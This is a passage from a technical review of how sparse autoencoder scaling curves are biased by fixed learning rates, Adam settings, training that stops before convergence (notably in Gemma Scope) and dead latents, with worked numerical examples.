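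Fixed learning rates are still common. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders on Llama-3.1 8B at four widths from about 16,000 to 128,000 latents, all with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. They study how often training can reuse stored activations, but their fitted law includes a width exponent of 0.486 and a ceiling of 0.760 on explained variance, or a floor of 0.24 on the unexplained share. At the same sparsity, k = 32, OpenAI's law has an exponent of 0.163 and a floor of 0.199.

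That looks like a large disagreement, but most of it disappears without the floor. At the largest training budget, the unexplained share falls from 0.347 at the narrowest width to 0.280 at the widest, a no-floor exponent of 0.103. OpenAI's law gives 0.092 over the same range. The difference is mainly in curvature: in the Llama data, the local exponent falls from 0.121 over the first doubling to 0.103 and then 0.083. A real floor would do this. So would a pure power law whose losses were about 1 per cent too high at 64,000 latents and 4 per cent too high at 128,000, well within the range of penalties in the language-model study. By the 1/√n rule, the largest usable rate falls by a factor of 2.8 across these widths. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting once and report no error bars, so their data can't separate a floor from a mistuned rate. (The widest autoencoder was also still improving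 with more tokens, which would have a similar effect.)

Other teams have chosen differently. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used OpenAI's 1/√n rule, while *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) swept the learning rate for every setting. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which studies a model closely related to the autoencoder, varied both width and sparsity but used the same manually chosen rates throughout. Zaher and colleagues had to use Google DeepMind's rates for Gemma Scope.

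Some evidence suggests that the exact learning rate matters little. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) rescaled the loss and raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 and 0.00075 for its baseline autoencoders on two larger language models. It found no noticeable difference in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and did no further tuning. This is reasonable when comparing two designs that differ by a wide margin. But a floor estimate needs losses accurate to a per cent or two, and a difference that small could easily go unnoticed on a plot of the trade-off.

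### Optimiser settings that act like a learning rate

Tuning the learning rate at every width isn't quite enough, because several other settings also change the effective step size, some by different amounts at different widths.

Most of these studies train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size:

step = η · ḡ / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, ḡ and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When √v is much larger than ε, the size of the step hardly depends on the scale of the loss. But each latent in a wide autoencoder is active on few tokens, so averaging over the whole batch can make its gradient tiny.

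Suppose the typical gradient is 8 × 10⁻⁸ in a narrow autoencoder and 10⁻⁸ in a wide one. With ε at 10⁻⁸, PyTorch's default, the narrow one takes 89 per cent of the intended step and the wide one only 50 per cent. With OpenAI's value of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, the figures are 99 and 94 per cent. Gao and colleagues found that results were not very sensitive to ε once it was small enough, and reduced it further for some of their largest runs. The default is less of a concern in a study such as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), where every autoencoder has 16,384 latents. In a scaling study, it could lower the effective learning rate for the wide autoencoders without the researchers noticing.

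Weight averaging replaces the final weights with a running average over recent steps, which smooths out overshooting. OpenAI used it in all its experiments and found it made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. With OpenAI's coefficient of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. At 131,072 tokens per step, that is about 13 per cent of a one-billion-token run but less than 2 per cent of an eight-billion-token run, so the average includes proportionally more of the early, worse weights in short runs. In its L(C) experiments, OpenAI handled this by taking the lower of the averaged and unaveraged losses.

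Learning-rate decay lowers the rate near the end of training so that the weights settle. Anthropic's recipe reduces it to zero over the last 20 per cent of steps, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, does so over the final third. OpenAI kept the rate constant because the decay schedules it tried did not consistently reduce the number of tokens needed to converge. This result concerns only the speed of convergence, and OpenAI's paper still lists scheduling among the likely improvements.

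Decay also means that each training length on a curve needs its own run. A loss read halfway through a longer run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, because the learning rate has not yet dropped. One long run gives a usable loss at every shorter length only if the rate is constant.

Gradient clipping shrinks any update whose gradient exceeds a set size. OpenAI needed it to keep training stable at high learning rates for its GPT-4 autoencoders, and found that it substantially affected the compute-limited loss, L(C), but not the converged loss, L(N). The same was true of batch size, provided the other settings were appropriate. Converged losses therefore seem less sensitive to these choices, which is a point in favour of L(N) curves.

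Anthropic clips the gradient norm at 1 at every width. Conerly and colleagues noted that the reconstruction loss at the start of training rose with width, and suggested that a better initialisation might make clipping unnecessary. Clipping may have slowed the early training of wide autoencoders more than that of narrow ones. By January 2025, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team was initialising the encoder weights at a size inversely proportional to width. It had also raised its default learning rate fourfold to 0.0002, enlarged the batch and changed the activation function. Copying only the learning rate into another setup is risky because the rate is part of a whole training recipe.

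### Can a rate tuned at one width transfer to others?

Instead of sweeping the learning rate at every width, one can save compute by rescaling the network so that the best rate stays the same. Maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, aims to do this with rules for how initial weights and learning rates should change with width. Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) explain in *Sparse maximal update parameterization* that the wider an ordinary network is, the more its activations grow during training. μP keeps the activations and their updates at a constant scale. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows for a simplified, linear network that the best rate then approaches a non-zero constant as width grows, whereas under the standard setup it falls towards zero.

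A September 2024 blog post, *Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), works out rules for JumpReLU autoencoders. Let m be the new width divided by the width at which the experimenter tuned the rate. The procedure is:

1. Tune the learning rate at the base width.
2. Divide the variance of the initial encoder and decoder weights by m, along with that of the encoder offsets and thresholds. The reconstruction is a sum over latents, so its variance would otherwise grow with their number.
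3. Divide the learning rates of the same parameters by m.
4. Leave the decoder offset's initial variance and learning rate alone, because its length is that of the activation vector and doesn't change.
5. Multiply the reconstruction by 1/m, to offset correlations that develop between activations and decoder directions during training.

These rules conflict with OpenAI's measurements. From 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, these rules cut the learning rate 64-fold, while the 1/√n rule cuts it eightfold. The conflict probably arises because the derivation assumes that the number of terms in the reconstruction grows with width. At fixed sparsity that number stays constant, so a TopK autoencoder with k = 32 adds up 32 directions at either width.

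The post's treatment of the encoder is also doubtful. *LpWM* (2026) explains that, with Adam, μP normally scales a layer's learning rate by the inverse of its number of inputs. An autoencoder's encoder has d inputs at every width, so by that rule its rate should stay the same. The post lowers it on the grounds that the gradient grows with width, but Adam largely cancels changes in gradient size. The post is unfinished, with a placeholder where part of the derivation should be, and it reports no experiments.

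No published study appears to have tested μP on sparse autoencoders, so the closest evidence comes from other sparse models. *LpWM*, which studies world models (networks that predict how an environment will change), argues against using one learning rate at every latent width because differences in optimisation could be mistaken for differences in the representations. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders. *LpWM* found that the rate usually transferred across widths under μP. *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues, 2025) also reports transfer between mixture-of-experts models with layers of different widths. But widening an autoencoder at fixed k is more like adding experts while keeping the number of active ones constant, so that result doesn't settle whether the rate would transfer between autoencoders of different widths.

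Even for ordinary networks, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls learning rate transfer "a heuristic without guarantees". It would be simple to test transfer directly on autoencoders by training at several widths under the μP rules, sweeping the base rate at each, and checking whether the same base rate gives the lowest loss at every width. Running the same sweep under the 1/√n rule would show which rule works better at fixed sparsity. Until someone does this, a team that relies on either rule beyond the widths it has swept can't rule out the few per cent of excess loss that would change its estimate of the loss floor.

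## What happens when wide autoencoders are not trained to convergence?

Wide autoencoders need more tokens to converge than narrow ones. Training every width on the same number of tokens, or increasing the number too slowly with width, therefore flattens the scaling curve and can raise the fitted loss floor. How much this matters depends on what the curve is used for. Researchers use two different rules for deciding when to stop training.

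### Two rules for when to stop

To draw an L(C) curve, researchers train autoencoders at many combinations of width and training length. Compute grows with width times tokens, so training 16,384 latents on 8 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training 131,072 latents on 1 billion. For each compute budget, the researchers keep the run with the lowest loss, then fit the curve to these runs whether or not they had converged. In Anthropic's April 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues adopted this method from language-model pretraining.

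For an L(N) curve, Gao and colleagues train every width until the loss stops falling, to within some tolerance, regardless of how much compute that takes. They describe the result as a bound on the best reconstruction their training method can achieve. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so total compute grew roughly as n^1.65. An autoencoder 64 times as wide therefore takes about 950 times as much compute to train to convergence.

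Dividing by the same 1.65 converts a width exponent into a compute exponent. If the reducible error of converged autoencoders falls as n^(−0.181), as in OpenAI's joint law at k = 50, then along the same runs it falls as C^(−0.11). The L(C) curve lies at or below that line, because at every budget the choice also includes wider autoencoders stopped early. A width exponent from one paper cannot be compared with a compute exponent from another without this conversion, which is only approximate.

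### Is L(C) a fair comparison?

Gao and colleagues call L(C) "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A language model's loss measures the quality of its predictions, which are what people use the model for. People use an autoencoder for its latents, and the loss is only a rough guide to their quality. The reconstructions aren't needed, since the original activations are already available.

Reconstruction is also easier for a wider autoencoder. With k = 32, there are about 2^330 possible sets of active latents at a width of 16,384, and about 2^522 at a width of 1,048,576. The list of active latents can therefore carry 58 per cent more information about the input at the larger width, not counting how strongly each one is active, so a lower loss there doesn't necessarily mean the latents are better.

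Taken literally, this objection applies to L(N) curves too, because the bottleneck loosens with width however long the training lasts. But under L(C), the width is chosen by its loss, so a wide autoencoder with half-formed latents can beat a narrower one with finished latents and end up on the curve. In the same Transformer Circuits Thread update, Conerly and colleagues report that in some cases, training half as many latents for twice as long, with the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1 per cent but reduced the number of active latents by 30 per cent. The two runs had nearly the same loss, but the difference between them would matter to anyone who wanted to interpret the latents.

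Compute is limited, though, and an L(C) sweep directly shows how to divide it between width and training length. An L(N) curve may describe autoencoders that the team lacks the compute to train to convergence. L(C) also needs no definition of convergence. Gao and colleagues say that in practice they would ideally train to some budget between those for L(C) and L(N). But treating an exponent or floor from an L(C) curve as a fact about the activations is a mistake, because the curve also depends on how quickly the optimiser makes progress.

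Batch size can distort comparisons between autoencoders that are not trained to convergence. OpenAI used batches of 131,072 tokens to spread the work over many processors, while earlier studies used 2,048 or 4,096. A billion tokens make about 7,600 weight updates at OpenAI's batch size and 244,000 at 4,096. If both runs stop there, the large-batch run may well have a higher loss because it has made far fewer updates, even though both runs use the same nominal compute. If both continue until they stop improving, with suitable optimiser settings, the difference in loss disappears.

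Gradient clipping also affects L(C) far more than L(N). OpenAI clipped gradients for its GPT-4 autoencoders but not for its GPT-2 small ones, so comparing the two models' L(C) curves also compares clipped with unclipped training. The same problem can arise within a single curve. If a team uses larger batches for its widest autoencoders because those need more processors, the L(C) curve may bend where the batch size changes.

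### How many tokens does convergence take?

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew with autoencoder width n, as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens. Both exponents are rough averages over several values of k, and the team warns that the number of tokens also depends on the learning rate.

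That warning matters because the largest usable learning rate falls as 1/√n. If halving the rate doubled the number of tokens needed, the falling rate alone would make that number grow as n^0.5, and width itself would account for only the remaining n^0.1 or n^0.15. A team that trains every width at one learning rate might find a quite different trend.

The trend also has to break eventually. The average latent is active on k/n of tokens, so if k is fixed and the number of tokens grows as n^0.65, the number of times it is active during training is proportional to n^(−0.35). An autoencoder 64 times as wide gives its average latent less than a quarter as many training examples, and at some enormous width it would get less than one. Gao and colleagues make this argument, but add that with infinitely many random directions, some latent would match any input before training began, so the exponent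 could stay very slightly below 1. They doubt this matters at realistic sizes.

In the simple model by Michaud and colleagues, where each latent represents one feature, the number of training tokens needed grows much faster with width. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−1.18). If an autoencoder is 64 times as wide, its rarest feature occurs about 135 times less often, so training needs about 135 times as many tokens to include that feature the same number of times. OpenAI's trend gives only 15 times as many. One possible explanation is that the loss converges before the autoencoder has fully learned its rarest latents, because each of them affects the loss so little.

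"Converged" depends on the stopping rule as well. OpenAI's description of L(N) specifies convergence to within some ε but attaches no number to it. To see why the rule matters, suppose that the excess loss decays exponentially during training:

excess(T) = E · exp(−T/τ)

Here T is the number of tokens, E is the excess at the start, and τ sets how slowly an autoencoder of a given width learns. A natural rule is to stop when the loss improves by less than some amount s per token. The rate of improvement is the excess divided by τ, so training stops when

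excess = s · τ

If τ grows as n^0.65, so does the excess loss that remains when training stops. Suppose an autoencoder with 16,384 latents stops 0.001, or 0.2 per cent, above its best loss. With the losses from OpenAI's joint law at k = 50, one with 131,072 latents then stops 1 per cent above its best loss, and one with 1,048,576 stops 4.6 per cent above. A three-point fit gives a floor of 0.27 instead of 0.19 and an exponent of 0.26 instead of 0.18, even though all three runs met the same convergence test. OpenAI may well have used a better rule. One such rule stops training when the latest doubling of the token count has improved the loss too little, which gives autoencoders that learn slowly proportionally more time.

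### The Gemma Scope schedule

Most of the public evidence on how scaling varies across layers comes from Gemma Scope, and its autoencoders did not train to convergence by any common rule. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, list three token budgets: 4 billion for the narrowest width, 16 billion for the widest and 8 billion for everything in between. Zaher and colleagues compared this schedule with OpenAI's n^0.65 trend. They took 4 billion tokens as the reference for 16,384 latents. An autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents is 64 times as wide, so it would need 4 × 64^0.65, or about 60 billion. It got 16 billion, roughly a quarter. The same calculation for every width gives:

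| Latents | Tokens used (billions) | Tokens needed (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 | 4 (assumed) | 100% |
| 32,768 | 8 | 6.3 | 127% |
| 65,536 | 8 | 9.8 | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 | 15.5 | 52% |
| 262,144 | 8 | 24.3 | 33% |
| 524,288 | 8 | 38.1 | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 | 59.7 | 27% |

By this estimate, the autoencoders with 524,288 latents are even further from convergence than those with a million. Filtering removed the most points at these two widths.

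The estimate assumes that an exponent measured on TopK autoencoders for GPT-4 also holds for JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, which it may not. OpenAI also lowered the learning rate as width grew, while Lieberum and colleagues used 0.00007 for every run. Their wide autoencoders may therefore have converged sooner than the trend predicts, possibly to a worse loss. If the exponent were 0.6, as measured for GPT-2 small, the widest autoencoder would need about 49 billion tokens, and its share would rise to a third.

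The figure of 4 billion tokens for the narrowest autoencoders to converge is also a guess. If they had converged after 2 billion, every share in the table would double. Earlier convergence is plausible because Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, so 4 billion tokens meant nearly a million training steps, 32 times as many as at OpenAI's batch size.

The direction of the bias is more certain than its size. The training budget doubles with each eightfold increase in width, from 16,384 to 131,072 to 1,048,576 latents, so it grows as n^(1/3), where n is the number of latents. If the training needed for convergence grows faster than this, wider autoencoders stop further from convergence.

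These are the only three widths at two of the 9B model's showcase layers. If OpenAI's joint law at k = 50 gives the converged losses and each halving of the token share raises the loss by 2 per cent, the exponent fitted without a floor falls from 0.092 to 0.083. When the fit includes a floor, the exponent stays at 0.181 and the floor rises from 0.192 to 0.215. At 5 per cent per halving, the exponent is 0.070 without a floor and 0.180 with one, and the floor is 0.250. The floor absorbs almost the whole error because the excess loss grows in even steps from one width to the next.

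The middle layer of each model has autoencoders at all seven widths, but their token budgets increase unevenly. Five consecutive widths got 8 billion tokens each, and the widest got 16 billion. Lieberum and colleagues also trained the widest autoencoders, which have a million latents, with a different range of sparsity penalties, and they exclude them from their matched series of widths. The point that most influences the fitted floor therefore comes from a somewhat different training setup.

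None of this is a criticism of Gemma Scope, which was released as a public resource and not as a scaling study. Storage alone gives a reason to cap the training budgets, because the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single site and layer of the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes.

The exponents that Zaher and colleagues report for every layer are less sensitive to undertraining than the floors. They rest on two widths, and the wider one received 81 per cent of its estimated training requirement in the 2B model and 52 per cent in the 9B model. At 2 per cent per halving of training, the fitted exponents would be too low by only 0.004 and 0.009, respectively. Zaher and colleagues also state that their exponents describe the released autoencoders under this schedule, not a family trained to convergence.

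They also argue that the schedule can't affect their main finding, that a layer's geometry predicts its exponent, because this is a claim about how predictable the measured exponents are. They are right about prediction, but the schedule could still be part of the reason geometry predicts the exponent. If autoencoders learn strongly curved layers more slowly, the token budget alone would give those layers shallower slopes. They partly address this with a synthetic experiment, in which they trained TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces at five widths from 256 to 4,096, with the same convergence criterion and step limit throughout. The geometry still affected both the rate of improvement and the error at the largest width.

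### OpenAI's missing point

OpenAI trained its largest GPT-4 autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues did not have the compute to train it to convergence, so they left it out of the L(N) series. The number of tokens needed for convergence scales roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so this autoencoder would have needed about six times as many tokens and 97 times as much compute as one with a million latents.

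OpenAI was right to leave its 16-million-latent autoencoder out of the fit, since an unconverged point at the wide end tends to push the fitted loss floor up. But this also removed the best available test of whether the floor exists. At k = 50 and 16 million latents, OpenAI's law predicts a loss of 0.274, while a curve with no floor, fitted through the law's values at 16,384 and 131,072 latents, predicts 0.239. That gap of about 15 per cent is four times the gap at one million latents.

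An unconverged run can show that a floor of 0.274 is too high, but it can't confirm the floor. If the run's loss is already below 0.274, the floor is too high, because more training would lower the loss further. If the loss is above 0.274, the cause could be either a floor or too little training.

### Later releases and smaller studies

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's second collection, covers five Gemma 3 models. At four layers of each, it provides residual-stream autoencoders with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million latents. These four evenly spaced widths are a much better basis for estimating a floor than the two available at most layers of the first collection. The team kept the learning rate at 0.00007 and the batch size at 4,096, but lengthened the warm-up of the sparsity penalty from 10,000 steps to 50,000. The paper describes only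 what changed from the first release, and it does not list token budgets among the changes. If the old budgets carried over, an autoencoder with 262,144 latents got twice as many tokens as one with 16,384, whereas the n^0.65 trend suggests six times as many.

*Llama Scope* (2024) provides TopK-style autoencoders at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. By the same trend, the wider ones need about 2.5 times as many tokens to get equally close to convergence.

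Smaller studies often train every width on the same small number of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained all its GPT-2 small autoencoders on 300 million tokens at a single learning rate. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using about 28.7 million tokens for each, less than 1 per cent of the number used for Gemma Scope's narrowest autoencoders. This can be enough to compare designs at the same width, but a curve drawn through the two widths would partly measure how close each was to convergence after 7,000 steps.

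A training budget that rises with width can have the opposite effect and make the curve too steep. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports squared errors for two Gemma Scope autoencoders of nearly equal sparsity: 1.72 at 16,384 latents and 1.59 at 32,768. A power law with no error floor, fitted to these two points, has an exponent of 0.11. But the wider autoencoder was trained on twice as many tokens. If another 4 billion tokens would have lowered the narrower one's error by 2 per cent, the exponent would be 0.08.

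### Can a converged autoencoder still improve?

An L(N) curve measures the loss that a particular training method reaches, and a different optimiser might reach a lower loss. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain why standard optimisers are slow to learn rare features. If a feature is active on a fraction ρ of inputs, averaging over a batch multiplies the gradient for its decoder direction by ρ. With plain gradient descent, a feature that is 1,000 times rarer is therefore learned 1,000 times more slowly. If the i-th most common of n features has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), the slowest feature takes at least n^a times as long to learn as the fastest.

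Adam partly corrects this by rescaling the update for each weight. In a simplified setting, with the activations known and Adam's rescaling held fixed, Vafaii and colleagues show that the slowest direction can still take at least n^(a/2) times as long. With a = 1, this bound grows as n^0.5, reaching 128 for 16,384 latents and 1,024 for 1,048,576. OpenAI measured similar growth in tokens to convergence, at n^0.6 and n^0.65. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that rare latents make wide autoencoders slow to train.

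The proposed remedy is the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probability distribution rather than how far it moves the weights. Under idealised conditions, every feature is then learned at the same rate, regardless of its frequency. BeFOND, an autoencoder with no encoder, uses this idea and finds its active latents by repeated refinement. With 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it needed about 6 million training tokens to match the score of Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on 8 billion. The test measured how well single latents detect concepts.

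The ratio of more than 1,000 is weak evidence about reconstruction loss, because the paper tests concept detection, targeted changes to a model's behaviour and the recovery of known features in synthetic data. Concept detection also seems to depend only weakly on training length. A conventional design that the same team trained on just 50 million tokens scored 0.774 at this width, about the same as Gemma Scope's 0.7735. BeFOND reached 0.789 with the same 50 million tokens but used more compute per token.

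The closest thing to a test of the learning rule is a baseline that, like BeFOND, refines its latents repeatedly, but trains its decoder with Adam. It scored 0.751, though it also differs from BeFOND in other ways.

The theory suggests that the share of the loss that Adam fails to remove grows with width, because wider autoencoders have rarer latents to learn. This growth is what matters for scaling curves, and researchers could check for it by training autoencoders of several widths to convergence with Adam, then continuing with natural-gradient updates to the decoder. If the loss then fell by a larger percentage for the wider autoencoders, part of the L(N) floor would be due to Adam.

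## How do dead latents distort a curve plotted against width?

A dead latent is one that has not activated over a stated number of tokens, usually 10 million. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction but still counts towards the autoencoder's width. Wide autoencoders usually have a larger share of dead latents than narrow ones, so the number of live latents grows more slowly than the width plotted on the horizontal axis. This makes the fitted exponent too small. If the dead share jumps at the widest autoencoders, it can also produce a floor in the fit where none exists.

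### How latents die

When a latent doesn't activate on a token, its output is zero and no reconstruction gradient reaches its encoder weights. A latent that stops activating on all tokens can therefore recover only if other parts of the autoencoder change.

Some latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain this by splitting a latent's pre-activation (its value before the sparsity rule applies) into two parts:

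w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here w is the latent's encoder direction and μ is the mean activation vector. Only the second part varies from token to token. If μ is large, the first part dominates, so latents that point away from the mean have negative pre-activations on every token and ReLU sets them to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, many latents that point weakly towards the mean die too, because the few latents best aligned with it fill all k places on every token.

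Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance as γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When γ is large, the share of latents that are dead at the start in a TopK autoencoder is approximately

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) − C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a check over 100,000 tokens. Width enters through k/n. At γ = 4 and k = 32, the formula gives 97 per cent dead at 16,384 latents and 99.8 per cent at 1,048,576. An autoencoder 64 times as wide would therefore start with only about three times as many live latents.

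Most language models are far from this extreme. With the same settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, a protein model. Starting the autoencoder's shared offset, b_pre, at the mean activation removes the constant part of the activations. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of latents that were dead initially from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. OpenAI starts the offset at the geometric median, a similar central point, so this cause probably matters little for its curves.

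Latents also die during training. An L1 penalty raises the loss for every activation, so a latent that has not yet learned a useful direction tends to activate less and less. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's February 2024 update, Templeton, Batson and Henighan suggest that this explains a large cluster of rarely active, hard-to-interpret latents in very wide autoencoders. High learning rates can also kill latents, as can Adam's momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps moving a silent latent's weights in an outdated direction.

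### Why wide autoencoders have more dead latents

At a fixed sparsity k, only k latents can activate on each input, however wide the autoencoder is. The average latent in a wider autoencoder therefore activates less often, so it has fewer chances to learn something useful, and stale momentum has more time to alter its weights between activations.

Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found up to 90 per cent dead latents in an autoencoder with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. With countermeasures, only 7 per cent were dead in their 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues report the dead share at three widths on Claude 3 Sonnet, using a 10-million-token window:

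| Width | Dead share | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest autoencoder has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11.4 times as many live ones.

### Converting the exponent to live latents

Let m be the number of live latents. If the loss follows a power law with exponent α in nominal width, the exponent per live latent between two widths is

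α_live = α · ln(n_hi / n_lo) / ln(m_hi / m_lo)

Across the Claude autoencoders, width grows 32-fold and the number of live latents grows 11.4-fold, so the conversion factor is ln 32 / ln 11.4, or about 1.42. Templeton and colleagues published no width exponent, but an illustrative exponent of 0.10 in nominal width would become 0.14 in live latents. (The rounded growth figures, 34-fold and 12-fold, give the same result.) With these exponents, halving the loss would take about 1,000 times the width but only about 130 times as many live latents.

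The factor is 1.42 for both steps in the table, from one million latents to four million and from four million to 34 million. A straight line on logarithmic axes would therefore stay straight after the conversion, and a reader could not tell from the original plot that its slope was too shallow. If the dead share were the same at every width, the slope would not change.

A sudden rise in the share of dead latents bends the curve. Suppose the loss is a pure power law in the number of live latents, with an exponent of 0.10 and a value of 0.480 at 16,384 live latents. If the dead share is zero at a width of 16,384, 10 per cent at 131,072 and 60 per cent at 1,048,576, the losses are 0.480, 0.394 and 0.347. Fitting a power law plus a constant to these losses against nominal width gives a floor of 0.29, even though the underlying power law has no floor.

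Dead latents can also make the exponent appear to depend on sparsity. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) reports counts of dead latents in TopK autoencoders on Llama-3.1 8B at several widths and values of k. The table uses the counts for the residual stream at layer 15, and its last column again assumes an exponent of 0.10 against nominal width.

| k | Dead at 16,384 | Dead at 65,536 | Growth in live latents | Exponent per live latent |
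|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27% | 61% | 2.1-fold | 0.185 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 19% | 3.3-fold | 0.116 |
| 128 | 0.07% | 0.44% | 4.0-fold | 0.100 |

If each live latent were equally useful at every k, the curve against nominal width would be much flatter at k = 32 than at k = 128. The exponent in OpenAI's joint law also rises with k, but OpenAI's autoencoders probably had too few dead latents to explain much of the rise. Even if the narrowest autoencoder had none, correcting for the 7 per cent dead at 16 million latents would raise an exponent of 0.10 only to 0.101.

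Dead latents also don't seem to explain why OpenAI's TopK curve was steeper than its ReLU curve. Gao and colleagues report that their baseline autoencoders generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones.

The exponent fitted to nominal width is still the right one for forecasting the loss of a wider autoencoder trained the same way, provided the fraction of dead latents keeps following its trend. But it can't support claims about how many directions the activations require, because a better way of preventing dead latents would change the exponent even if the subject model stayed the same.

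### Why live latents are an imperfect measure of capacity

Replotting the losses against live latents corrects the count, but a wide autoencoder with dead latents is not equivalent to a narrower one with the same number of live latents. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 12 million live latents, but it used the compute per token of 34 million, and its learning rate and training length were chosen for that larger width. Some of the live latents may also have been dead for many gradient steps before they revived, which left them less time to learn. On an L(C) curve, C includes the compute used on dead latents, whichever way researchers count width.

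Live latents also differ in usefulness. With 32,768 latents on Llama's attention output and k = 50, Wang and colleagues compared three training methods:

| Method | Live latents | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 16,624 | 0.334 |
| Auxiliary loss on dead latents | 32,713 | 0.322 |
| Initialisation in high-variance directions | 32,764 | 0.317 |

The auxiliary loss nearly doubled the live count but lowered the error by only 3.4 per cent. The new initialisation lowered it by another 1.7 per cent with almost no change in the live count. In Wang and colleagues' scaling runs, from about 16,000 to one million latents, the auxiliary loss also gave the least improvement for a given number of live latents. They conclude that the latents it revives add little to reconstruction.

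Counting every live latent as a full unit of capacity can overstate capacity, because some may be near-duplicates and others may convey little information. An outside replication by Neel Nanda found that the encoder directions in the rarely active cluster Anthropic studied were extremely similar to one another. When the mean activation is large, latents aligned with it activate on nearly every token and convey little about any of them.

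### How the token window changes the count

The number of latents counted as dead in an autoencoder depends on how many tokens researchers test it on. If a latent activates independently on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it stays silent for T tokens is about exp(−pT). A latent that activates once in 5 million tokens on average has an 82 per cent chance of staying silent for 1 million tokens, 67 per cent for 2 million and 14 per cent for 10 million. Published studies use test lengths across this range, so the fractions of dead latents they report are not directly comparable.

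A fixed window also excludes more rare latents as autoencoders get wider, so a window that works well for narrow autoencoders can fail for wide ones. Suppose the rarest of 16,384 latents activates once in 20,000 tokens, and frequencies fall with rank as i^(−1.18), as in the earlier convergence example. The rarest of 1,048,576 latents then activates about once in 2.7 million tokens, and a 10-million-token window misses it only 2 per cent of the time. The rarest of 16.8 million activates about once in 71 million tokens, and the same window misses it 87 per cent of the time. About four fifths of the latents at that width would activate less than once per window on average. OpenAI's dead share of 7 per cent suggests that the frequencies of its latents are much less uneven than in this example.

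If the window excludes useful rare latents, the live count grows too slowly with width and the converted exponent is too high. The 0.14 in the Claude example could therefore be an overcorrection. But rare latents aren't necessarily useful. *SynthSAEBench* reports that some latents that looked dead over one million samples activated occasionally, and attributes this to training having settled into a poor solution. This happened at a low sparsity of 15, even with an auxiliary loss.

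### Do the countermeasures depend on width?

Most methods for preventing or reviving dead latents have a setting that may need to change with width. If a method works less well in wide autoencoders, using the same settings at every width doesn't make the points on a curve comparable.

Resampling periodically resets dead latents. Those that have been silent for a whole window of training get new weights that point towards directions the autoencoder reconstructs badly. OpenAI did this four times per run for its ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small. Latents reset late in training have little time to learn, and a wide autoencoder may have many more of them. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's January 2024 update, Jermyn and Templeton report that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders can be dead even with resampling.

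Their alternative, ghost gradients, gives dead latents a training signal at every step:

1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction and its error vector.
2. Run only the latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens, replacing ReLU with an exponential function so that they all produce an output and receive a gradient.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between that output and the error vector, rescale it to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

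This method pushes dead latents towards explaining what the live ones miss. It often left no dead latents, though it roughly doubled the compute. The 2-million-token threshold doesn't change with width, so in a wide autoencoder the method may also act on latents that work but rarely activate. Its benefit can also depend on the size of the language model. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's February update, Conerly reported a big improvement on one-layer models but little difference on larger ones. By March, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, other changes to training had made several of the team's earlier improvements unnecessary.

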